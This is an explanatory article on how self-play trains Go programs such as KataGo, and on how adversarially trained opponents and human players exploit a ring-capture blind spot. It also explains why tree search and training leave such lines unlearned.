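# Why self-play training can leave superhuman game AIs with narrow blind spots that no human player would have

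## How does a program learn a game by playing itself, and what counts as a blind spot?

In self-play training, a game program generates its own training data by playing against itself or recent copies of itself. This requires the rules of the game and a great deal of computing, but no records of human games. Since 2017, self-play has produced programs that play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) far better than any person. The strongest downloadable Go program of this kind is KataGo, which the programmer David Wu first released in 2019.

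Some of these programs have odd weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that repeatedly make KataGo lose large ring-shaped groups of stones, even though these opponents lose to human amateurs. A human who was otherwise as strong as KataGo would not have this problem, and it's not obvious why a program should. Most of the evidence comes from Go, so a few of its rules need explaining first.

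### The rules of Go that matter

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but they can be removed from the board. Each player's final score is roughly the number of intersections they occupy plus the empty ones they surround, though the counting differs a little between countries. The higher score wins. White usually gets a few points for moving second, plus a half point to rule out draws.

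Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. Diagonal contact doesn't count. A group's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group comes off the board.

A lone black stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, the empty points directly next to it. Two black stones side by side have six. Three in a straight row have eight, but three in an L have only seven, because the empty point inside the bend touches two stones and counts once. If White plays on one of those seven, White needs six more moves to capture the group. A lot of fighting in Go depends on comparing two such counts. When a black group and a white group surround each other and neither can escape, the one with fewer liberties normally dies. Beginners learn to settle these races by counting the liberties on the board.

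A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe. If the group is black, White can fill every liberty on the outside, but then has to play inside an eye, where the white stone would have no liberties of its own. That works only if the stone takes Black's last liberty, and it never does, because the other eye is still open. Black can therefore ignore the group for the rest of the game. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is dead unless it can win a race against one of the groups around it, and players often leave dead stones on the board instead of spending moves to remove them. Knowing what to ignore is a large part of playing well, but a player who misjudges a group can leave it unattended for fifty moves.

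The last rule prevents endless repetition. If Black captures a single stone, White can sometimes capture straight back and restore the earlier position, and the two could repeat this forever. All common rule sets forbid the immediate recapture. The strict version, common in computer Go, forbids every move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

### The self-play loop

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, began its training on records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no human games. It started from random moves, and after three days of self-play it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi. KataGo belongs to this family, with many changes that reduce the computation needed for training. According to Wang and colleagues, it took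 513 days of computation on a single V100, a data-centre graphics chip, to overtake two earlier open programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. By the time of the attacks, KataGo's networks had been trained for more than 15,000 V100-days.

These programs centre on a neural network that takes in a position and produces two outputs. One gives every legal move a probability of being worth playing, and the other estimates the chance of winning from that position. The parts that produce them are commonly called the policy network and the value network, even though they share most of their layers. Both outputs are random at the start of training.

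Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations in small steps called visits. Each visit starts at the current position and follows continuations that the search has already examined until it reaches a new position. The program adds that position to the tree, gets an estimate from the value network, and uses it to update the running average of every move on the path. It chooses which branch to follow using a formula that favours moves that the policy network rates highly and moves that have turned out well so far. Visits therefore concentrate on the moves that still look good after some looking ahead. The usual measure of how long the program searches is the number of visits it makes before playing a move.

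The program then uses the visit counts to choose its move. It usually plays the move with the most visits, with some randomness during training so that games differ. The other side chooses its moves the same way, using the same network, until one side wins.

These data train the two outputs differently. The policy network learns to match each move's share of the search visits. Suppose a search makes 800 visits (AlphaZero's setting in training), with 480 to one move, 240 to a second and 80 to a third. The training target for that position is then 60%, 30% and 10%, with 0% for every other move. If the policy network had given the first move only 20%, training raises that figure. The next time, the network's first estimate is already close to what previously took 800 visits to work out, so the search can use more of its visits further down the tree.

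The value network learns to predict a game's result. Training labels every position from a finished game with that game's winner and moves the network's estimate towards that label. Over millions of positions, the luck of single games averages out.

AlphaGo Zero put both goals into one quantity to make as small as possible. For a position where the search spread its visits in proportions $\pi$, the policy network gave probabilities $p$, the value network estimated $v$, and the game ended in $z$ (+1 for a win by the player to move, −1 for a loss), the quantity is

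$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing large. The first part shrinks as the value estimate approaches the result. The second, a sum over all moves $a$, shrinks as the policy network's probabilities approach the search's proportions. KataGo adds further outputs, such as a prediction of which player will end up owning each point of the board. It ignores them when choosing moves, and they are there because they speed up learning.

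Then the loop repeats. Search plays better than the network alone, so training brings the network's play closer to the search's, and the improved network makes the next search better. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest KataGo network of their time was comparable to a top-100 European player when it played straight from the policy network, without search, and much stronger than the best humans when it searched with 4,096 visits per move.

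The label $z$ records who won when the same program played both sides. This is usually good evidence of who *should* win, since both sides play well. But if both sides overlook the same capture, the game continues as though the capture didn't exist, and $z$ records the result of that game.

### What counts as a blind spot

Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions and perfect play is out of reach, so any Go program must have weak spots, as Wang and colleagues point out. If every weak spot counted as a blind spot, the term would apply to every program and be useless.

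A blind spot is a narrow class of positions that an otherwise strong program misjudges badly. To count as a blind spot, the error has to recur whenever that kind of position comes up, so that an opponent can plan on it. A much weaker player also has to be able to avoid the error or exploit it.

A weakness counts as a blind spot only if it recurs in a recognizable kind of position and the player is strong elsewhere. A program may misread one complicated fight and lose by half a point, but if nobody can identify what that fight had in common with others, opponents can't deliberately exploit the mistake. Beginners also misjudge ring-shaped groups, but this isn't a blind spot because they misjudge most other positions too.

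To tell a blind spot from an ordinary loss to a better player, we can check whether the winner also beats weaker players. Suppose a newer KataGo network beats an older one 95 times in 100. The older network is strong by any human standard and loses regularly, but this isn't a blind spot, because the newer network is better at Go and would beat amateurs too. Wang and colleagues rule out this case, saying they would hesitate to call it an attack if someone merely trained a stronger Go player with less computation. They looked for an opponent that beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo crushes, since such an opponent can't be winning by general skill. The ring-capturing opponents meet this test, since they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings and a human amateur could beat them.

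The definition uses human players as the standard. Every human presumably misjudges some positions that KataGo handles well, but nobody calls those human blind spots because there is no weaker human-like player to point them out. "Narrow" is also a matter of degree. Neither problem matters much for the ring-shaped groups, where the gap between what the program does and what a club player sees is very large, but some other candidates are borderline.

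### What "superhuman" means in 2026

The first test needs a standard of strength, and a match played with a handicap in Seoul in July 2026 seemed to upset the obvious one. Shin Jinseo, the Korean professional ranked first in the world, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, which meant he played Black and had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Many people will have seen headlines like that of PC Gamer's September 2026 article, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, which doesn't mention the handicap.

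Shin had a two-stone handicap in all three games. The Korean business daily 이데일리's *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (2026) described a match in which the handicap changes with the results, so one would expect him to get more help after a loss. He lost the first game, on 17 July, by resignation, but the second, on 19 July, was again played with two stones. Shin won it by 4.5 points. The Korean reporter 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, credited him with the first win by any professional over KataGo in an official game, and mentioned the two stones in the same sentence. Shin also won the decider on 21 July, by 11.5 points, and the Hong Kong paper 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) again gives the handicap as two stones.

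Shin also had more time to think. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). This is probably the smaller of his two advantages, since KataGo already outplays the best humans at 4,096 visits and can make far more than that in 20 seconds on good hardware.

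Two stones are worth a lot at this level. 羊城晚报 put the head start at about 17 points, and 信報財經新聞 put it at 18.5, with a 99% chance of winning. That percentage presumably comes from a Go program, and if so, it applies to games between two players of the program's own strength. Shin had already lost once from the same start. On these figures, KataGo won back about 12 points in the second game and 7 in the third before the games ended. The margins are a rough guide at best, because a player who is ahead will give up a point or two for safety. Still, they look like those of a stronger player failing to catch up.

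Shin played to protect his lead. In the second game he opened with the "flying dagger", a very long standard sequence in one corner. According to 羊城晚报, he chose it because it uses up much of the board early and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. The third game had little fighting, and the Seoul daily 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) attributed the result to his playing for territory and avoiding battles. Commentators saw no sign that he had used a known blind spot. Some thought KataGo handled the handicap poorly because it learns mainly from games between equals and so gets little practice at luring a weaker opponent into trouble. That may well be right, but it is a weakness across handicap games in general, and it took the best player in the world to profit from it, so it clearly fails the test of the weaker player.

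After the match, "superhuman" still means that the program beats the best humans on even terms with a normal amount of search. The best-known even games against top professionals, Lee Sedol's in 2016 and Chinese champion Ke Jie's 3–0 defeat in 2017, were against earlier and weaker programs. The Seoul match suggests that the gap is about two stones for Shin at 20 seconds a move, though three games give only a rough estimate. The gap is probably wider for other professionals. In *Code Name*, a Go forum thread about a different series of handicap games between professionals and AI, xela expected the starting handicap to be three or four stones.

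## What happens when a superhuman Go program is attacked through a blind spot?

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as their target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. If an attack worked there, it would probably work on many other systems too. The victim was the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating in 2022, frozen so that it learned nothing during the attack. They then trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat the victim.

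Freezing the victim matches how people use Go programs, though it may look unfair. Anyone who downloads KataGo has a fixed copy and can play against it as often as they like.

### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary learned in much the same way as KataGo, with its own policy network, value network and tree search. The main difference was that it played against KataGo, the victim, instead of against itself. The team wanted it to beat KataGo, so it learned only from the positions it faced on its own turns. Learning from KataGo's moves as well would have made it play more like KataGo.

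The search also had to change. Any tree search must assume something about how the opponent will reply, and in self-play the program can use its own policy network for both sides. Whenever the adversary's search reached a position with the victim to move, it instead ran the victim's policy network on that position and drew a reply from the resulting probabilities. Suppose a move loses to the correct reply, but KataGo's policy network gives that reply a probability of only 2%. An ordinary search would reject the move once it found the refutation, while the adversary's search would rate it highly.

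To predict the victim's replies, the adversary needed to run the victim's network on any position it chose, but it didn't need to see the weights. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its model of the victim was too simple because it used only the policy network, which is weaker without search. Wang and colleagues built a more accurate version that runs the victim's full search for every simulated reply, but this multiplies the compute required by the victim's number of visits. They used the simpler version for their main results.

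The researchers started the adversary from random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have required more access than they wanted to assume, and they thought a random start would encourage the adversary to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo. But a random player loses every game against a strong one, and the value network can learn very little from constant losses. KataGo's extra training outputs helped, since a program can learn to predict who will own each point of the board even from a game it loses badly.

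The team also trained the adversary against progressively stronger victims. In the longer of their two main training runs, the adversary first played an early, weak KataGo network that didn't use search. Each time it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network, through eleven networks in all. After that, the victim's network stayed the same, but its search increased from one visit per move to 131,072. The adversary made 600 visits per move throughout. Its network was far smaller than the final victim's and needed about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

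### The first exploit: passing too early

The first adversary took 20.4 V100 GPU-days to train, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's final network playing without search. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes how it won with hardly any fighting. The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board, drops a few stones into KataGo's area, and then passes. KataGo, which seems to be far ahead, passes too, and two passes in a row end the game.

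Two humans would agree that the stray stones were dead and take them off, and KataGo would win easily. Games between programs need scoring rules that a computer can apply without that agreement. The team used KataGo's version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which an empty region counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. This version removes some dead stones before counting, but only those that couldn't live however many moves in a row their owner made, so the stray stones stayed on the board. They touched nearly all the empty space in KataGo's area, so that space counted for neither player. KataGo scored almost nothing beyond its own stones, and the adversary won with its corner.

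In the 250 of these games that Wang and colleagues looked at, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. It won the other three, in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's last move, its value network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, KataGo predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one pass away from losing by about 86.

Many Go players thought this was cheating. In the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one commenter argued that KataGo plays by the rules people use and would have won under any of them. On this view, the adversary won only because of a scoring convention.

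Part of this objection is mistaken. KataGo has settings that make it pass early as a courtesy to human opponents, but Wang and colleagues had switched them off. The network also receives the rules as part of its input, and it had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others. Wang told critics that KataGo can also recognize that passing loses if it searches a little. So the network misjudged the game by more than 200 points under the rules it was playing by.

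A stronger form of the objection is that the error hardly matters because, as another commenter pointed out, almost nobody runs KataGo with so little search, and looking one pass ahead is what search is for. The team's later measurements support this. The adversary's win rate fell from 100% to 15% when the victim made eight visits per move, and at 32 visits the exploit stopped working. A more accurate model of the victim raised the win rate at eight visits to 88%, but at 16 visits it was only 8%. The abstract of the paper's first version, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), had reported that the adversary won more than half its games against a nearly superhuman KataGo. The team didn't get the same result when it repeated the tests with settings closer to normal match play. The passing exploit relies on a real error in KataGo's network, but it doesn't beat KataGo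 when the program searches enough to play at a superhuman level.

The team patched KataGo by hand so that it could pass only when every legal move it had left lay inside its own permanently safe territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this version. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly in ordinary play, since the patched program won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when both used 2,048 visits.

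The patch did introduce one small weakness. Go has standoffs called seki, where two groups share their last liberties and whichever player moves first loses stones. Both players should leave a seki alone, but a player who isn't allowed to pass eventually runs out of other moves and has to play there. One adversary, which the team had started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up these standoffs repeatedly. It beat the patched KataGo but lost to the unpatched one, so any new attack had to work against both versions before it could count as a weakness of KataGo itself.

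### The second exploit: capturing a ring

The team repeated the attack from random weights against the patched program, and this time the adversary eventually learned to capture rings. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, reviewed samples of its games from different stages of training. He could find no common plan in the captures that won its early games, which were against weak networks.

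After about 220 million training steps, the adversary had a recognizable method. It let the victim build one huge group with few liberties and scattered single stones around it that the victim could capture at any time. The victim would then fill one of the group's last two liberties to make a connection, and lose the whole group. This worked on strong networks without search and almost never on KataGo at 4,096 visits. Surprisingly, it also worked less and less well on the weakest network in the sequence. According to Pelrine, the weak network makes many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, as human beginners do, and some of those moves happen to save the group.

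Rings took over at about 270 million steps. The adversary needed nearly 500 million before it regularly beat KataGo with search.

The project's page *Game analysis* also reproduces Pelrine's move-by-move analysis of one of the adversary's typical wins. KataGo played Black and used 1,600 visits per move. The adversary, as White, played badly from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, an assessment a strong human would have agreed with.

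At move 20, White began a small group in one quarter of the board. It became a "square four", which has too little room for two eyes, so a Go player would normally consider it dead. Elsewhere White stayed close to the edges and let Black take the centre. Pelrine suspects this helps later, because KataGo is then so strong in the centre that it doesn't respond to White's moves there.

Black surrounded the small white group with stones that joined into a closed loop. At move 74, White started building a second wall around the outside of the loop, making use of the supposedly dead stones inside. This took more than a hundred moves and left white stones on both sides of the loop.

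Unless Black's ring can make two eyes or break through the outer wall, its survival depends on a race to capture the White group inside before White captures the ring. Suppose the ring has eight liberties, the inside group has five, and they share none. White needs eight moves to capture and Black needs only five, so Black can safely play elsewhere for a while. White fills two liberties, and Black ignores both moves. After White's third move the ring has five liberties left, but Black moves next and still wins the race by one move. If Black plays elsewhere once more, White's fourth move leaves the ring with four liberties against five. The ring is then lost, although White still needs four more moves to take it off the board.

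The real game followed the same pattern, though the position was messier. KataGo, playing Black, could have saved the ring at any time before White's move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought someone who had played for only a few months might have found one of the saving moves, but KataGo didn't play any of them. After move 189 the ring could not be saved, and White won by 83.5 points.

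KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Sometimes the estimate swings up and down first. In another game from the same page, played at 4,096 visits, it was 91% at move 248 and below 1% at move 250. It was back above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268, and below 1% again at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move.

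### How often it works, and what it cost

The finished adversary won all 1,048 of its games when the patched KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough for superhuman play, the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched version. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version at that setting, so the patch didn't create this weakness. Even at ten million visits per move, KataGo lost more often than it won.

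The games tend to end with large margins, whether the adversary wins or loses. Among the sample games at 4,096 visits on the project's page *Cyclic attack*, the adversary won most of its games by more than 100 points and lost two, by 155.5 and 231.5 points. Such margins are to be expected, because the adversary gives away most of the board and relies on one enormous capture.

Pelrine also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In every one, the victim had formed the ring the adversary needed, or all but one stone of it. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it played wrongly and let the victim save the group. This was partly because its simplified model of the victim predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended, so the adversary played elsewhere. The real KataGo was using search and was about to defend. In the other six, the victim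 broke through the outer wall, though its moves could equally have been routine ones for finishing a won game.

Training this adversary took about 2,223 V100-days, or 14% of KataGo's training computation. An earlier version had used only 7.6% and already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The full run took about one million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. Most of the computation was used to choose KataGo's moves, since by the end KataGo was using up to 131,072 visits per move.

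Training the adversary took 2,223 V100-days, more than four times what KataGo originally needed to overtake ELF OpenGo. Judging by compute alone, one couldn't rule out that the adversary had simply become very good at Go.

### A novice beats the adversary

To rule this out, Tony Wang, a Go novice and one of the paper's two lead authors, played the adversary. According to the project's page *Human games*, he won by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. He also beat the earlier, passing adversary twice, each time by more than 250 points on a board with 361 intersections.

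The team then put the ring-capturing adversary on KGS, a public Go server, for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

In all these games the adversary used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and people don't play like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, because the adversary is much less effective even against other versions of KataGo. This evidence is indirect, but the adversary would have to improve a great deal to challenge a decent club player.

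So a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals who would crush the novice. Results like this are non-transitive, and rating systems have no place for them. Under the Elo system, which chess and Go both use, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent should win a share

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of their games. Winning 97.3% corresponds to a gap of about 620 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at only 512 visits would have a rating of about 4,500 on a scale where the best human had 3,845. Adding 620 to that would put the adversary above 5,100, well over a thousand points clear of every human alive, yet KGS ranked it among the novices.

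The adversary is good at beating KataGo but otherwise bad at Go, so a single rating can't describe both results. More search visits normally make a Go program stronger, but giving the adversary more than 600 didn't raise its win rate and may have lowered it. It wins because it has learned one kind of position that KataGo misjudges and how to steer the game there, not because it reads further ahead than KataGo.

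### Winning without a computer's help

Pelrine then tried the attack himself. He studied the adversary's games beforehand and had no help from a program while playing. On the KGS server he faced JBXKata005, an independently run, customized version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available there. He won 14 of 15 games. In the one he lost, he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

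Pelrine then gave the same program handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and won every time. A professional who received nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine. Shin Jinseo received a two-stone handicap when he played KataGo in Seoul, while Pelrine, an amateur, gave nine stones to a version of it. By move 141 of the nine-stone game, Pelrine had surrounded the ring with a wall full of gaps, and the program could easily have made the ring safe or captured important stones. It did neither, and resigned at move 227.

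Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. In the game against KataGo, he had placed the inside group by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the position so that KataGo's best move, by ordinary standards, was to complete the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes the method step by step. The attacker makes a small group with barely enough room to live inside the program's territory, lets the program surround it, and builds a loose wall around the surrounding stones. The attacker then starts filling those stones' liberties, even if the count suggests that the attacker is losing the race, because the program will usually play elsewhere. The post warns readers that they probably can't do this themselves. Pelrine had reached 6 dan, one step below the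 top amateur rank, which the post compares to an international master in chess.

Attacking takes much more skill than defending, because the attacker has to set the trap and also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine said that a human would find the trap "easy to spot", according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*. In the LessWrong discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one commenter observed that most people are much less reliable than the trained adversary at building the ring, since they haven't learned how to keep each program from accidentally interfering. But once people have a winning position, they tend to be more careful and shut off every escape, while the adversary often leaves the victim chances to save itself.

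### Other programs have the same weakness

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without retraining it, against two other programs at superhuman settings. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). At first, some readers took these low win rates as a sign that only KataGo had the problem.

But the adversary was at a severe disadvantage. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict replies, so it often mispredicted the moves of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Wang also pointed out that even a 3.5% win rate is strange, because a player who won that often against the top-ranked human would be rated among the top 250 in the world, yet this adversary loses to a weak amateur. It won by capturing rings, as it had against KataGo.

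Positions that people set up by hand provide more direct evidence. David Wu, KataGo's creator, reported in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that he had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent AlphaZero-type program, on ring positions. All three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. He thought the adversary's win rates against those programs were low mostly because it hadn't trained against them. A person who can adapt does seem to do better, as Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players have since used rings to beat Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that nearly every program people had been able to test shared the weakness.

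### Does it matter that a computer found it?

Press reports of Pelrine's wins in February 2023 described them as a human comeback that had relied on a computer. The Financial Times, which broke the story, noted that another computer had identified the flaw. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* said Pelrine used another program's suggestions, which could be taken to mean that he had help during the games. Some LessWrong readers made the complaint more carefully, arguing that perhaps the machine deserved the credit for beating KataGo, because a training run had found the strategy using up to 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training.

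*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* treats this as ordinary preparation. Chess players use computers to study their opponents, and the player still gets credit for the win when the preparation works. One commenter replied that someone who could query a perfect simulation of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, millions of times would be a borderline case. The post's author agreed that such a search would find flaws, but expected that only another top grandmaster could use them.

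Pelrine learned a general idea from the adversary's games rather than a list of exact moves, which would have been useless as soon as a program answered differently. He applied the idea to other programs, from different starting positions, with handicaps the adversary had never trained on. It took a computer to find the weakness, but a much weaker player could use it once he knew about it.

Professionals and enthusiasts had studied with KataGo for years, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness in this way. Part of the reason is that the early moves of the attack are bad. They give the opponent most of the board in return for a capture that any competent human would prevent, so a player who wants to play well has little reason to try them.

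## Why does self-play stop visiting losing lines, and what goes unlearned?

Human players rarely start a ring attack, because its early moves are bad. Self-play filters out such moves too, and more thoroughly. The tree search uses a rule to decide which moves get any visits, and training then copies the search's decisions back into the policy network. A line that gets few visits in one round of training gets even fewer in the next.

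### The rule that picks moves

On each visit, the search walks down from the current position one move at a time. At every position on the way, it takes the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the move's estimated value, the average over the positions the search has evaluated after it, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. $P(a)$ is the probability that the policy network gives the move. $N$ is the number of visits to this position in the current search, and $n(a)$ is the number of those that went on to $a$. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term, a bonus for rarely visited moves that grows slowly as the search goes on and shrinks each time the move is visited. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, uses $c = 1.1$. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela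 Chess Zero, an open chess program built on AlphaZero's design, follows the same rule.

Suppose $c$ is 1.5 and the search has made 800 visits, nearly all of them to one move that the policy network strongly favours. Another move has had no visits, and its value is 0.5 lower. Since $1.5 \times \sqrt{800}$ is about 42.4, the unvisited move's bonus is $42.4P$. The favourite's bonus has shrunk to about 42.4/801, or 0.05. The unvisited move is therefore chosen only if $42.4P$ exceeds 0.55, which requires a $P$ above about 0.013. With a $P$ of 0.001, its bonus is only 0.04 and it gets no visits. It would get none even if its value equalled the favourite's, because 0.04 is less than 0.05.

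A move without visits has no average yet, so programs fill in a default. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) explains that plain AlphaZero uses zero, which represents an even game. With that default, the gap of 0.5 would arise when the favourite gives a 75% chance of winning. KataGo starts from the average value of the position itself and subtracts up to 0.2, but it subtracts nothing at the root (the position where the search begins) on turns when it adds random noise there. With Wu's constants in the formula, an untried move needs a $P$ of only about 0.12% to get a visit at the root of an 800-visit search with noise. But a position a few moves deeper may get only 20 visits, and an untried move there needs about 9%. The search therefore tries single odd moves fairly readily but very rarely explores sequences of them.

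If a move's first visit returns a bad estimate, the search usually doesn't visit it again. That visit replaces the move's default value with the value network's estimate and halves its bonus, because $1 + n$ goes from 1 to 2. In the first example, a move whose estimate is 0.5 below the favourite's needs a $P$ of about 2.6% to get a second visit.

### How a neglected move disappears from the data

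The policy network trains on each move's share of the visits, so a move with no visits gets a target of 0%. Training lowers the move's $P$, so its bonus is even smaller in the next search. The program almost never plays the move, so the positions that follow it drop out of the training data. The value network then receives no results from those positions, and nothing corrects the bad estimate that helped steer the search away from the move.

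According to KataGo's documentation, this loop may occur in training. If the search keeps undervaluing a tactic, "the entire training window fills with data that reinforces that undervaluation", and the move's probability falls to nearly zero. The window is the recent data that training samples from. In Wu's main run it grew from 250,000 positions to about 22 million, out of 241 million generated, so the early games had dropped out of it long before the end.

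The same documentation shows three positions in which an older KataGo network missed the correct move, having given it a probability of 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008% respectively. When all moves have equal values, visits are roughly proportional to $P$, so a move at 0.008% would get about one visit in 12,500. Wu's full searches in training made at most 1,000 visits. Each probability was measured at only one point in training, so we can't tell from them whether training lowered the probabilities or never raised them.

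Some of the narrowing happens without any misjudgement. The leading move gets a slight advantage from the 1 in the formula's denominator and because visits come in whole numbers. Even when two moves are equally good, visits tend to be split between them more unevenly than the probabilities used to guide the search, and training reproduces the uneven split.

A search also needs enough visits to produce move probabilities that differ from the policy network's. Wu notes that a search with few visits usually stays close to $P$, which leaves the policy network little to learn from. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) likewise warns that searches that use little compute can produce many positions but hardly any new information about which moves are good.

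One variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, keeps unvisited moves from automatically getting a training target of zero. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains that this variant builds its targets from estimated values instead of visit counts, and that the value network supplies the estimates for unvisited moves. A good move can then keep a decent target without being searched. But if the value network itself underrates the move, the target will probably stay low.

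### What the program loses with a dropped line

Most of the lines that self-play drops do lose, and dropping them is a large part of what makes self-play efficient. But a program can learn to avoid a bad line without ever learning how to punish it. Refuting a bad move requires the right replies, and the program practises those only in games where one side plays the bad move.

The ring attack fits this description. In the game that Pelrine analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring until late on, so the attack would have lost against perfect play, and the policy network was right to give it a low probability. But KataGo had not learned how to defend against the attack, especially when to stop playing elsewhere and rescue the ring.

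A program may even learn a defence and later forget it, because old games leave the training window. A user in the forum thread *KataGo Ladder Blindness* reported a possible case involving a ladder, a long chase in which every move threatens to capture. An earlier KataGo network had no problem with the position, but the highest-rated network of its size at the time suggested a game-losing move after more than 500,000 visits. One position isn't enough to establish why this happened, but a network can evidently get worse at some positions even as it gets stronger overall.

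In other cases, the program drops a good line because an early, weak network misjudged it. The best evidence comes from *Updates and a New Run*, a 2019 post by Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo. It describes an attempt to teach KataGo a single Go problem, number 120 in a Japanese collection from 1713. Many people consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Programs trained by ordinary self-play missed many of its key moves, and the post attributes this to highly unusual shapes and fights that need great precision.

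KataGo then trained for another week on the same 28 graphics cards, with about 70% of its games starting from the problem. About a sixth of those began at the problem's first position and the rest at positions along lines that people or the program had already explored. Nobody told it which moves were right. By the end it had rediscovered most of the surprising tactics that people had found over the years, including one very strange move that it found only in the last few days. It also suggested three new moves in the main line.

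So the network could learn these tactics once enough games reached the positions where they arise. The experiment was informal, according to the post, and had no comparison run that always started from the problem's first position. Such a run would have helped show how much it matters to start partway along a line, where the program doesn't have to choose the unlikely moves that lead into it.

A smaller example comes from *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), which announced new tables of deeply searched openings for the 9-by-9 board. One move that had looked noticeably worse than its rivals in the 2024 version became a possible, though shaky, draw after a larger search. Evaluations of most accepted main lines held, while many of the big changes were among moves that had already looked suspect. The update involved more search and no new training, but it shows that the evaluation of a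 neglected line can change when the line is searched further.

In self-play, a refuted line and a wrongly abandoned one both end up with a tiny prior probability $P$ and hardly any visits. Telling them apart requires playing games down each line.

### Why the opponent in self-play doesn't find the hole

In self-play, Black and White use the same network, so when Black overrates its position, White may make the same mistake and miss the win that would have corrected the estimate.

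Suppose Black's ring is in danger, but the network still gives Black a value of +0.98, and therefore gives White −0.98. Neither player then has an apparent reason to play there, whether to defend the ring or to attack it. White will choose the capturing sequence only if its moves have a high enough value or probability, and the same error has lowered both. Both players move elsewhere, Black wins, and the result appears to confirm the network's estimate.

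If the network overrates an attack, the error tends to correct itself, because White tries the attack and loses, and training lowers the estimate. Self-play is therefore much better at correcting overestimates of an attack than underestimates. This follows from how the program chooses moves, but how much of KataGo's trouble with rings it explains is an empirical question.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest that playing only one opponent, with the same strength and way of reasoning, may discourage exploration and leave a program stuck with a faulty way of judging whether groups are safe. This remains a conjecture because they reached it by ruling out another explanation. KataGo's developers have released its whole training history, so someone could check more directly by taking positions where a ring attack works and tracking the probability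 that successive networks assign to the attacking moves.

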